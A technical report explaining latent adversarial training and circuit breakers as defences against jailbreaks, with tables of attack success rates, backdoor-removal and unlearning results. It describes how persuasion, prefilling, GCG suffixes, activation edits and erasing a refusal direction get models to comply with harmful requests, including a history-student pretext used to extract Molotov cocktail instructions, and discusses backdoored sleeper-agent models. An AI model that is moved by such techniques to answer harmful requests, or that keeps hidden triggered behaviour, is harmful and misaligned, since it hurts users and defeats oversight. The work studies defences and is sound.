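# Defending language models against jailbreaks by training their internal representations, and why the result is hard to interpret

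## What is a jailbreak, and what does it mean to defend a model from the inside?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of writing, then train it to act as an assistant, which includes refusing requests for things like malware or weapons instructions. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. Most defences filter the model's inputs or outputs, or train it on examples of the answers it should give. In 2024, researchers published defences that instead train the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a request and writing a reply. Latent adversarial training alters these activations during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the changes, and circuit breakers disrupt the activations behind harmful text.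 Both made models much harder to jailbreak in the original tests, but what they change inside the model is far less clear.

A jailbreak can be ordinary persuasion rather than a technical trick. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to insult the user, which it usually declines to do. The model complied 32% of the time when the message claimed that Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI, had promised it would help, and 72% of the time when the promise was attributed to Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer. Newer models resist persuasion better, but not reliably. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, held 126,000 conversations with three models that reason before answering, and found that persuasion raised compliance with requests for drug synthesis from 35.3% to 51.3%.

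Jailbreaks have become more dangerous as models have become more capable. According to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its latest models in 2026 over concerns that users could coax them into revealing security flaws in software. A reusable jailbreak matters more than a prompt that happens to work once. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, uses the term "universal jailbreak" only for an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found that some leading systems resisted every family of jailbreak tested, while others had many vulnerabilities.

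### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of steps called *layers*. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta used in many experiments on these defences, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part, a small network known as an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. For the token at position *i*, entering layer *l* with vector $x_i^{(l)}$, the arithmetic is:

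$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

This running vector is the *residual stream*. *Activations* is the general word for the vectors a model computes at each layer for each token. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

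Every part of the network reads from the same stream and adds to it, so what an early layer writes can persist until a late layer uses it. This also lets an experimenter, or an attacker who has a copy of the model, change the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a vector partway through the network.

### What the attacker can reach

Most attackers can only change the prompt. They may rephrase the request, translate it, put it in a story, or append a nonsense string that an automated search has found to work. Some can also write the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is how", and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. Anyone running an open model can also alter its activations directly.

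*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measured all of these on two open models whose only defence was ordinary refusal training. The figures are *attack success rates*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

| What the attacker controls | Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the request | Plain request, no attack | 57.8% | 12.4% |
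| Text of the request | PAIR: a second language model keeps rewriting the request | 69.5% | 18.7% |
| Text of the request | GCG: a gradient-guided search for a nonsense suffix | 88.7% | 44.5% |
| Start of the answer | Prefilling | 95.0% | 84.9% |
| Activations | Altering the vectors that stand for the input tokens | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Activations | Altering activations deeper in the network | 73.7% | 91.2% |

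Mistral gives a harmful answer to more than half of the plain requests, before any attack, so the Llama column is more informative. Llama 3 withstands most rewording, but it gives a harmful answer to five requests out of six when the first few words of its reply are prefilled. This pattern is consistent with training that mainly changed how the model begins a reply to a harmful request and had much less effect on its ability to write the rest. Tampering directly with activations is a harsher test than most deployed systems will face, and Zou and colleagues call the attack on the input vectors unrealistically strong. They include such attacks to approximate the worst an attacker could do.

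Attack success rates are less precise than they look. Another language model usually grades the answers, and it makes mistakes. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked answers by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" their grader counted were false positives. Small choices of set-up can also change the rates. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama 2 7B by editing its weights. The attack succeeded on 22.6% of requests with the model's default standing instructions in place and on 79.9% without them. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

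### Training a model to refuse

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *refusal training*, those examples show the model declining harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues, for instance, pair each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, and train the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer.

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what each layer does, but often it leaves them fixed and trains a small addition to them. A *LoRA adapter* adds the product of two thin matrices, *BA*, to each large weight matrix *W*, and training adjusts only *A* and *B*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Zou and colleagues install their circuit breakers this way, so anyone studying the defence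 can remove the adapter and compare the model with and without it.

*Adversarial training* goes beyond refusal training by looking for inputs on which the model fails and training on those. In its classic form it sets two optimisations against each other. For each example *x* with desired output *y*, an adversary looks for the small change δ that makes the model *M* do worst, and training then adjusts the weights θ to do well in spite of it:

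$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(M_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one, and ε caps the size of the change. This works directly on images because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Text is made of discrete tokens, so adversarial training on it requires a slow search through possible token strings. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, needed about 6,500 times as much computation as plain refusal training.

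The larger problem is that adversarial training tends to protect mainly against attacks similar to those in the training set. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against the R2D2 version of Mistral and 88.7% of the time against the refusal-trained version. PAIR, which was not used in R2D2's training, succeeded 59.9% of the time against the R2D2 version and 69.5% against the refusal-trained version. The comparison is rough because the two versions also differed in other parts of their fine-tuning. Even so, adversarial training is almost ubiquitous in state-of-the-art models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

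### Why researchers looked inside

A jailbreak rarely gives a model new knowledge. A user who mentions Andrew Ng, or prefills six words of a reply, supplies none of the knowledge in the harmful answer, so the model must have retained that knowledge through refusal training. By 2024, several lines of work pointed to the same conclusion.

The clearest demonstration used models simple enough to analyze closely. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) to count how often the letter *a* occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead, on data in which many or all of the strings contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A network could get those strings right by counting *a* and adding one, and the networks seem to have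 learned to do this. When a network had little practice at counting *b* in pretraining and was fine-tuned in small steps, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a* and damaged its ability to count *b*. Fine-tuning had left the old ability in place and added something small on top of it, which Jain and colleagues called a *wrapper*.

They tested the idea on models that write children's stories. These models had learned in pretraining to include plot twists on request, and were then fine-tuned not to. In two of the six variants, the fine-tuned model put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. But fine-tuning had only suppressed the ability. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the two fine-tuned models reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 81%,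 compared with 44% for the control.

Small models that count or write children's stories are much simpler than a chat model that refuses to explain nerve agents, and even in these small models a larger learning rate could sometimes change the computation more deeply. But results on full-sized language models were similar. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, list studies in which researchers brought back dormant harmful abilities by deleting some of a model's weights or by fine-tuning it on a handful of examples. They attribute this to ordinary fine-tuning supervising only behaviour and never directly shaping the representations underneath. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, describe an active debate over this wrapper picture, with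 other recent work finding that fine-tuning does change internal representations in meaningful ways. The evidence seems strong enough to say that fine-tuning *often* suppresses an ability without removing it, but not that it can do nothing else.

If the ability is still there, training the outputs harder will only thicken the wrapper. That was the case for training the activations.

### Reading the activations

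The simplest tool for working with activations is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the request was harmful. Using probes, Jain and colleagues could often still read the number of *a*'s from the middle layers of their counting models after fine-tuning had taught the models to report something else.

Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that goes with refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to reply. For each layer *l* and token position *i* they took the average over the harmful set and subtracted the average over the harmless set:

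$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while disturbing the model least in other ways. This vector is the *refusal direction*, *r*. Erasing it from an activation *x* means subtracting the part of *x* that lies along *r*, which gives $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is *r* scaled to length one. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this one direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

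A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a very large set, often many thousands. No one chooses the concepts in advance, so people try to label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. One feature might respond to French, another to requests about drugs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on 11 kinds of refusal and found a core of features common to all of them, along with others specific to particular categories.

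### Three things that go by the name of interpretability

People use "interpretability" to mean at least three achievements, some much harder than others, and much of the confusion about these defences comes from failing to distinguish them.

*Detecting a state* means telling from the activations that something is true, for example that a request is harmful. A good probe can do this even if the model doesn't use the information. In the counting networks, for instance, the number of *a*'s could be read from the activations even though the networks no longer output it.

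*Naming a direction* means finding a vector, labelling it and showing that adding or removing it changes the model's behaviour. The refusal direction is the standard example. This is better than detection because the intervention shows a cause, but it leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Google's Gemma 7B and asked for the health benefits of yoga, the model declined and explained that yoga can strain the body. The label "refusal" doesn't explain how later computation turned the vector into a fluent but silly excuse, which parts of the network write the vector, or what in the request triggers them. Abbas and colleagues, who work with the same kind of vector, acknowledge that they are uncertain what their directions mean.

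*Explaining a computation* means being able to follow its steps. Jain and colleagues came close to this for the counting networks. They found that a few neurons turn a count of *a* into a count of *b*, and that deleting those neurons undoes the change. In this report, a *readable account* means an explanation of this kind, a description of which parts of a model compute what, in terms that people can understand and test by intervening. This is a demanding standard, and a defence can work without meeting it. But with a readable account of a defence, people could look for its gaps by studying the mechanism, instead of having to keep attacking the model and hoping to think of the right attack before somebody else does.

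Researchers disagree about whether to aim for such accounts. *Mechanistic interpretability* works from the bottom up, tracing *circuits*, the connections among individual neurons or features that carry out a task. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed working from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across the whole network that go with a concept such as honesty or harm, and using them to monitor and steer the model. (Their main technique for reading these patterns, linear artificial tomography, is abbreviated LAT, but is unrelated to latent adversarial training.) They argue that tracing circuits takes too much manual labour, and that networks may not break down into circuits even in principle, since some keep working after researchers remove entire layers. They would still like to see both kinds of research. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering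 for Large-Language Models*, draws the same contrast between the two approaches. Circuit breakers grew out of the top-down approach, and several of the same people developed them. The name is a little misleading, because the method uses examples of harmful text and pushes the model's activations on that text somewhere else, without anyone having to find a circuit for harmful answers.

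## How does latent adversarial training work, and what did it achieve?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters a model's activations during training instead of its input. Researchers were using it on image classifiers by 2018, mostly as a way to resist small changes to pixels without much compute. Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn discussed related ideas as safety techniques in posts between 2019 and 2022. In March 2024, Casper and colleagues tried LAT on models of up to 7 billion parameters, including a chat model, to fix failures the developer has no examples of. A few months later, Sheshadri and colleagues used it to defend against jailbreaks.

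### One step of training

Cut the model in two at some layer. Call the lower part *f*, which turns a text *x* into activations, and the upper part *g*, which turns those activations into an output. Running the model normally means computing *g*(*f*(*x*)). Casper and colleagues train the weights θ of both parts on this objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

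This is almost the formula for ordinary adversarial training, but the change δ now applies to the output of *f*. It therefore alters what the model has computed about the text instead of the text itself. As before, ε caps the length of δ.

A training step starts by running *x* through *f* and holding on to the activations. An inner search, usually called the adversary, then looks for the δ that makes *g* do worst on the desired output *y*. It can use gradients, because activations, unlike tokens, are continuous. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss would change with each number in δ, moves δ a small distance η in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and shortens δ again if it has grown past the bound:

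$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \eta\, \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y)\big)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ denotes the shortening. After several rounds the search stops, and training holds δ fixed while adjusting θ so that the model gives the desired output despite δ. Each training step searches for a new δ, because the updated model may no longer be vulnerable to the old one. The finished model runs with its activations unaltered.

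Casper and colleagues clip the altered activations to the range of the unaltered activations in the same batch of examples. Otherwise the search might succeed by pushing the model into nonsensical states that are irrelevant to any real text.

### A small example

Suppose the activations at the cut are two numbers, *h* = (1, 0), and *g* multiplies them by fixed weights *w* = (3, 4) and adds the products to get a score. The model refuses a harmful request if the score is positive and complies if it is negative. Here the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, which is well above zero, so the model refuses.

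Let the bound be 0.5. The most damaging change points directly against *w*, which has length 5, so δ = −0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (−0.3, −0.4). The activations become (0.7, −0.4) and the score falls to 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5. In general, the worst score within the bound is

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} w \cdot (h + \delta) = w \cdot h - \epsilon\|w\|,$$

which gives 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. With a bound of 0.6 the worst score would be exactly zero, and with anything larger the refusal would turn into compliance.

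The lower score lets the model learn again from an example it had already mastered. Under the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.049 at a score of 3 and 0.474 at a score of 0.5. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training adjusts the weights, is about eight times steeper at 0.5.

Training can widen the margin. If *f* learns to produce (1.5, 0) for this request, the ordinary score rises to 4.5 and the worst score to 2. Training can also shrink the second weight, which contributes nothing to this refusal and only lets the adversary lower the score further. With *w* = (3, 0), the ordinary score is still 3, and the worst score rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Shrinking both weights in proportion doesn't help, because halving them also halves the worst score, to 0.25.

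That fix can also hurt the model's performance on other requests. A request with activations (0, 1), for example, scored 4 under the old weights and scores 0 under the new ones. If the model needed the second number for anything, it can no longer use it. This is the basic reason to expect adversarial training to reduce ordinary performance somewhat, and why the experiments below always report it alongside robustness.

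The example also shows why it matters to search for the worst direction. In two dimensions, a random push will sometimes point close to it. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, a random push of length 0.5 would typically move the score by only 2.5/64, or about 0.04, because the push would be nearly perpendicular to *w*. Casper and colleagues therefore included training under random changes of the same length as a control. If LAT worked only by making the model tolerant of noise, the random version should have done about as well.

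### Why defend activations that no user can touch?

Casper and colleagues want to defend against failures that the developer did not foresee, such as a new kind of jailbreak or a *backdoor* (also called a trojan), a hidden behaviour that some trigger in the input sets off. They alter the model's activations to produce such failures during training without knowing which inputs cause them. They are not worried about an attacker adding a vector to the residual stream, which somebody typing into a chat window can't do.

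A model poisoned with a backdoor, for example, might misbehave whenever a prompt contains one arbitrary string. There are far too many possible strings for a search over prompts to try them all. But the trigger can only work by putting the activations into a state that leads the later layers to produce the bad output, and a search over activations may be able to reach a similar state directly. Casper and colleagues expect this to be easier because activations represent text in a more compressed and abstract form. One internal state may correspond to many different prompts.

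A stronger version of the argument is that if a model behaved well under every change within the bound, it would behave well on every input whose activations fell inside the bound, including inputs nobody had thought of. Real text can produce only some of the activations the search may use, so the training problem is harder than the real one.

In practice, both parts of this argument are doubtful. Gradient search finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one. An unusual jailbreak may also push the activations well outside the bound, and training within the bound doesn't guarantee protection there. Raising ε covers more jailbreaks, but it also uses more of the model's capacity on states that no text could produce. Casper and colleagues found the size of the change hard to interpret or to choose on principle. They also tried measuring it relative to how much each activation value normally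 varies, and saw no clear difference. So only experiments can show whether resistance to altered activations carries over to altered prompts.

### The first tests

Casper and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on three tasks. They first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to give it eight backdoors, then fine-tuned it further on clean data, which contained no triggers, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or training under random changes to the activations. They repeated each method with different bounds and tested the model at many points during training, which gave them many models with different trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. They compared the methods by the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures.

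The image task used ResNet-50, a standard network that classifies photographs. Four of its backdoors responded to a small patch pasted onto the image, and four responded to something naturally present in some photographs. The researchers used 18 kinds of image distortion not used in training as new attacks.

The second task was to spot passages in which somebody gets hurt. The backdoors were specific mislabeled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data. One sentence, about a robot doctor healing a patient, had the label "injurious". The new attacks were passages that people had written by hand to fool an injury classifier.

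For text generation, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then tried to undo the effect of the undesirable ones by training on desirable text alone. Each backdoor tied a keyword to a nonsense sentence. For example, "delta" was followed by "A sickeningly prestigious profile shoots pineapples for laundry with a door." They did this once with Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers and once with BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled harmful or harmless.

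| Task | Where LAT altered the activations | New attacks, or unwanted text | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ResNet-50) | After the last convolutional block | LAT ahead, by 68% | LAT ahead, by 68% for patches and 1.5% for natural features |
| Injury detection (DeBERTa-v3-large) | Layer 3 of 24 | LAT ahead, by 1.1% | LAT ahead, by 1.0% |
| Text generation, Anthropic data (Llama 2 7B) | Layer 4 of 32 | No real difference | LAT ahead |
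| Text generation, BeaverTails (Llama 2 7B) | Layer 4 of 32 | LAT ahead | Ordinary adversarial training ahead |

The percentages measure how much more LAT improved the area under the frontier than ordinary adversarial training did. On images the advantage was large, except for the natural-feature backdoors. On injury detection it was about one percent, and LAT led only in the middle of the frontier, where ordinary performance and robustness are most evenly balanced. The language results, which are the ones that matter for jailbreaks, are much weaker than the image results.

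For both language tasks, "ordinary adversarial training" meant altering the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, because searching for adversarial text would have been too slow. No model in these experiments trained on adversarial text. The experiments therefore compare altering vectors at the bottom of the network with altering them three or four layers up.

The comparison also slightly favors LAT, because Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and keeping one that scored high on both ordinary performance and robustness. A developer worried about an unforeseen failure would have no such robustness score to guide the choice. The choice of layer matters. When they tested different layers of the injury classifier, most of the early ones worked reasonably well and layer 3 worked best. They describe LAT as less predictable than ordinary adversarial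 training and more work to configure.

Some of the training did harm. On images, ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the network more vulnerable to the 18 unfamiliar distortions. On Llama 2, all three methods sometimes entrenched a backdoor, so that further training on clean text made the model more likely to produce the nonsense sentence after its keyword. This happened only with certain settings and stopping points, but a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't check whether a given run has entrenched it. The losing result on BeaverTails is also puzzling, because the ranking of the methods reversed even though the eight backdoors were identical in both text-generation experiments and only the surrounding data differed.

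Casper and colleagues suggested that training against an adversary that aims for a specific bad output might be a good defence against jailbreaks, but they did not test any jailbreaks.

### Aiming at a harmful answer

In the two-number example, pushing the model away from refusing is the same as pushing it towards complying. But a language model can also fail to refuse by outputting gibberish, changing the subject or switching to French, and an adversary optimized only to make refusal unlikely may cause any of these. Training then makes the model robust against being pushed into gibberish, rather than into complying with harmful requests.

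Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a target. Each training example has a harmful request *x*, a refusal *c* and a harmful answer *r*. To make these, they had Mistral 7B write requests, Zephyr 7B (a version of Mistral tuned to be helpful) answer them, and Llama 2 refuse them. The adversary in *targeted LAT* looks for the change that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely:

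$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(r \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(c \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

The adversary minimises this. The first term is large while the harmful answer is improbable, and the second is large while the refusal is probable. Training then holds δ in place and adjusts the model's weights on the same expression with the two answers swapped:

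$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\log P\big(c \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(r \mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

So the model learns to refuse even when the adversary has altered its internal state to produce the harmful answer. On this view, a jailbreak is one way for a user to cause such a state through the model's input.

The adversary may alter the activations only at the tokens of the request, never at those of the answer. It optimises for one answer and the model then trains towards another, so the change has to sit on the part of the text that both have in common. This also makes the simulated failure a bit more like a real jailbreak, in which a user controls the request and the model writes the answer. (Prefilling is the exception.)

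Altering several layers usually worked better than altering one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose four layers spread through the network and set a separate bound on the change to each. In the jailbreak experiments, they altered layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32, and the search adjusted all four changes together.

A model could satisfy the defence loss by refusing everything. To prevent that, each batch also includes ordinary conversations from a public dataset called UltraChat, with no alteration to the activations, and their loss is added to the total:

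$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

For Llama 2, the benign loss trained the model to reproduce the answers in the UltraChat dataset. For Llama 3, it penalised the KL divergence between the new model and the original, which measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. The KL version generally worked better. A likely reason is that the UltraChat answers may be worse than what a good model would write, so copying them makes the model's own answers worse, while the KL penalty trains it to keep answering as it did before.

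The settings vary from study to study. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one implementation in full. The adversary makes changes of length up to 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. It takes 16 gradient steps to find each set of changes, and the model then gets four updates against that set, for 500 training steps in all. Training updates only a LoRA adapter of rank 64. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choice of dataset, layers and limit on the size of the changes all considerably affected the result, and they chose the limit by trial in every experiment.

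### How much harder the models were to jailbreak

Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), a strong defence that takes a lot of compute. R2D2 comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests with adversarial suffixes attached. At each of 500 training steps, it takes eight of them, improves each suffix with five steps of GCG search against the current model, and trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts. That adds up to 20,000 search steps, each of which requires running the model on many candidate suffixes.

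Nearly all the computation goes into this search. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives the number of forward passes for one suffix update as 5 × (*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of candidates tried per search step. With 500 candidates, updating a suffix once takes 2,505 runs of the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that, in a reimplementation of this style of training on three models, less than 3% of the computation went to training the model and the rest to looking for attacks.

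The table gives attack success rates in percent and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Figures for trained models are averages over three runs. "Embedding training", which *Efficient Adversarial Training* introduced, trains a model to refuse while only its embeddings are changed. The LAT rows show models trained with changes at the four deeper layers as well. AutoPrompt is an older attack related to GCG. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and here it also includes a GCG suffix.

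| Model and training | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, as released | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 46.4 | – |
| + refusal training | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 | 45.6 | 1x |
| + R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 | 6,558x |
| + embedding training | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 9x |
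| + embedding training and LAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 45.4 | 9x |
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 | – |
| + refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 | 1x |
| + embedding training and LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 9x |

LAT matched or beat R2D2 on every attack except AutoPrompt, with about 1/700 of the model runs and roughly 1/36 of the GPU hours. The result on PAIR is the most encouraging, because neither method trained on anything like it. LAT let through 2.5% of the PAIR attacks without training on adversarial prompts of any kind, compared with 6.5% for R2D2, which trained on GCG suffixes. *HarmBench* had suggested that adversarial training might need several different kinds of attack to generalise. Altering the activations seems to have achieved that generalisation with less computation.

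It is much less clear how much training the deeper layers contributed. On Llama 2, training on altered embeddings alone reduced the success rate of PAIR to 3.0% and of prefilling to 4.3%. Adding LAT reduced them further to 2.5% and 2.9%, but both differences are within the standard errors. Only the improvement on GCG, from 1.9% to 0.7%, looks larger than the noise. The table has no row for embedding training alone on Llama 3, so the two effects can't be separated for that model. The experiment mainly supports the broad claim that training against continuous changes to a model's vectors works well, and it offers only small differences as evidence that making those changes deep inside the network helps.

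Refusal training without an adversary also accounted for a good part of the improvement on Llama 3. It cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%. It did not help against PAIR, whose success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3%, and the full method made the clearest difference against that attack.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on the grader. The rates above come from StrongReject, which is built on GPT-4o. When Sheshadri and colleagues regraded the attacks with the *HarmBench* grader, PAIR's success rate against the released Llama 3 rose from 8.9% to 54.0%, and prefilling's rose from 48.8% to 72.9%. The defences ranked in much the same order under both graders.

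LAT modestly reduced the models' performance on ordinary tasks. Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone did not lower it. Llama 2 lost one point on MMLU, and its score on MT-Bench, which grades the quality of open-ended answers, fell from 0.633 to 0.586. To check for over-refusal, the researchers had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and counted stock phrases of refusal in the replies. After LAT, Llama 2 answered 96.2% of these requests, down from 97.6%, and Llama 3 answered 99.8%, down from 100%. Counting phrases would miss answers that were evasive or unhelpful without containing a stock refusal.

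Llama 3 was also trained against an untargeted adversary, which only tried to prevent a refusal. Compared with the version trained against a targeted adversary, it was about as robust or slightly less robust in most tests, but much less robust against prefilling and GCG. It also kept more of its general performance. A targeted adversary, however, trains the model only against the harmful answers in the dataset. Researchers were still working on removing the need for targets in October 2026, when *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* proposed a version meant to cover a broader range of behaviour.

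Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break the Llama 3 model by hand, and found it relatively but not very difficult. In one prompt that worked, the user posed as a history student who had heard about Molotov cocktails at school and wanted to know their history and how one is made. This ordinary pretence involved no optimisation, and the six attacks in the table might not have produced it.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

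Backdoors were the original motivation for LAT, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted version on them. They used five language models that other researchers had trained to have backdoors. Each model was harmless until the prompt contained its trigger, a string such as "SpyL4bb", and then it gave helpful answers to harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors without knowing the triggers, using only general examples of harmful and harmless answers.

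The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the other. A separate model scored the responses for safety, with higher scores for safer ones. When the prompts contained the trigger, the five original models scored between −12.9 and −4.6. After DPO they scored between −12.7 and −1.3, and one backdoor had become slightly stronger. After DPO with LAT they scored between 0.0 and 2.8. This was a large improvement, but the trigger still had some effect, since the same models scored between 3.1 and 4.3 without it. Adding LAT to DPO lowered MMLU scores by one point or less in every case but one, where the drop was 2.3 points.

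Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem. The problem is named after a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built a model with a hidden harmful behaviour and found that adversarial training could even strengthen it. The suggestion goes too far, because targeted LAT still relies on a fair guess about how a model will misbehave. In these tests nobody needed to know the trigger, but the adversary needed examples of roughly the right kind of bad behaviour to aim at. Its targets would not have included, for example, a backdoor that made the model write subtly faulty code.

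### Knowledge that comes back

The remaining experiments were about *unlearning*, which means training a model so that it no longer has some piece of knowledge. They are the most direct test of whether training removes what a model has learned or only suppresses it, which is the question that motivated the approach.

The easier case was removing Llama 2's knowledge of Harry Potter. Sheshadri and colleagues took an existing method, which fine-tunes the model on versions of the books with the distinctive names and details replaced by generic ones, and added an adversary that tried to bring back the original text. They measured how much the model's writing revealed about the books on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 2 originally scored 0.533. Their version of the existing method lowered the score to 0.042, and adding LAT lowered it to 0.027. The model trained with LAT also revealed less than the one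 trained without it when they asked in Spanish, used a jailbreak prompt or supplied a summary of the plot. Adding LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

The harder case was knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The WMDP test of this knowledge uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so a model that knows nothing should get about 25%. Zephyr 7B got 62.5% on the biology questions. The researchers applied LAT on top of two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the dangerous text badly, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains it to move its activations on that text towards a fixed random vector.

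They then tried to bring the knowledge back by training the model on just two examples of the dangerous text, repeated up to 20 times, and kept the best score it reached.

| Method | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, untouched | 62.5% | – | 59.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 56.6% |
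| RMU | 31.9% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| RMU with LAT | 25.0% | 43.0% | 58.0% |

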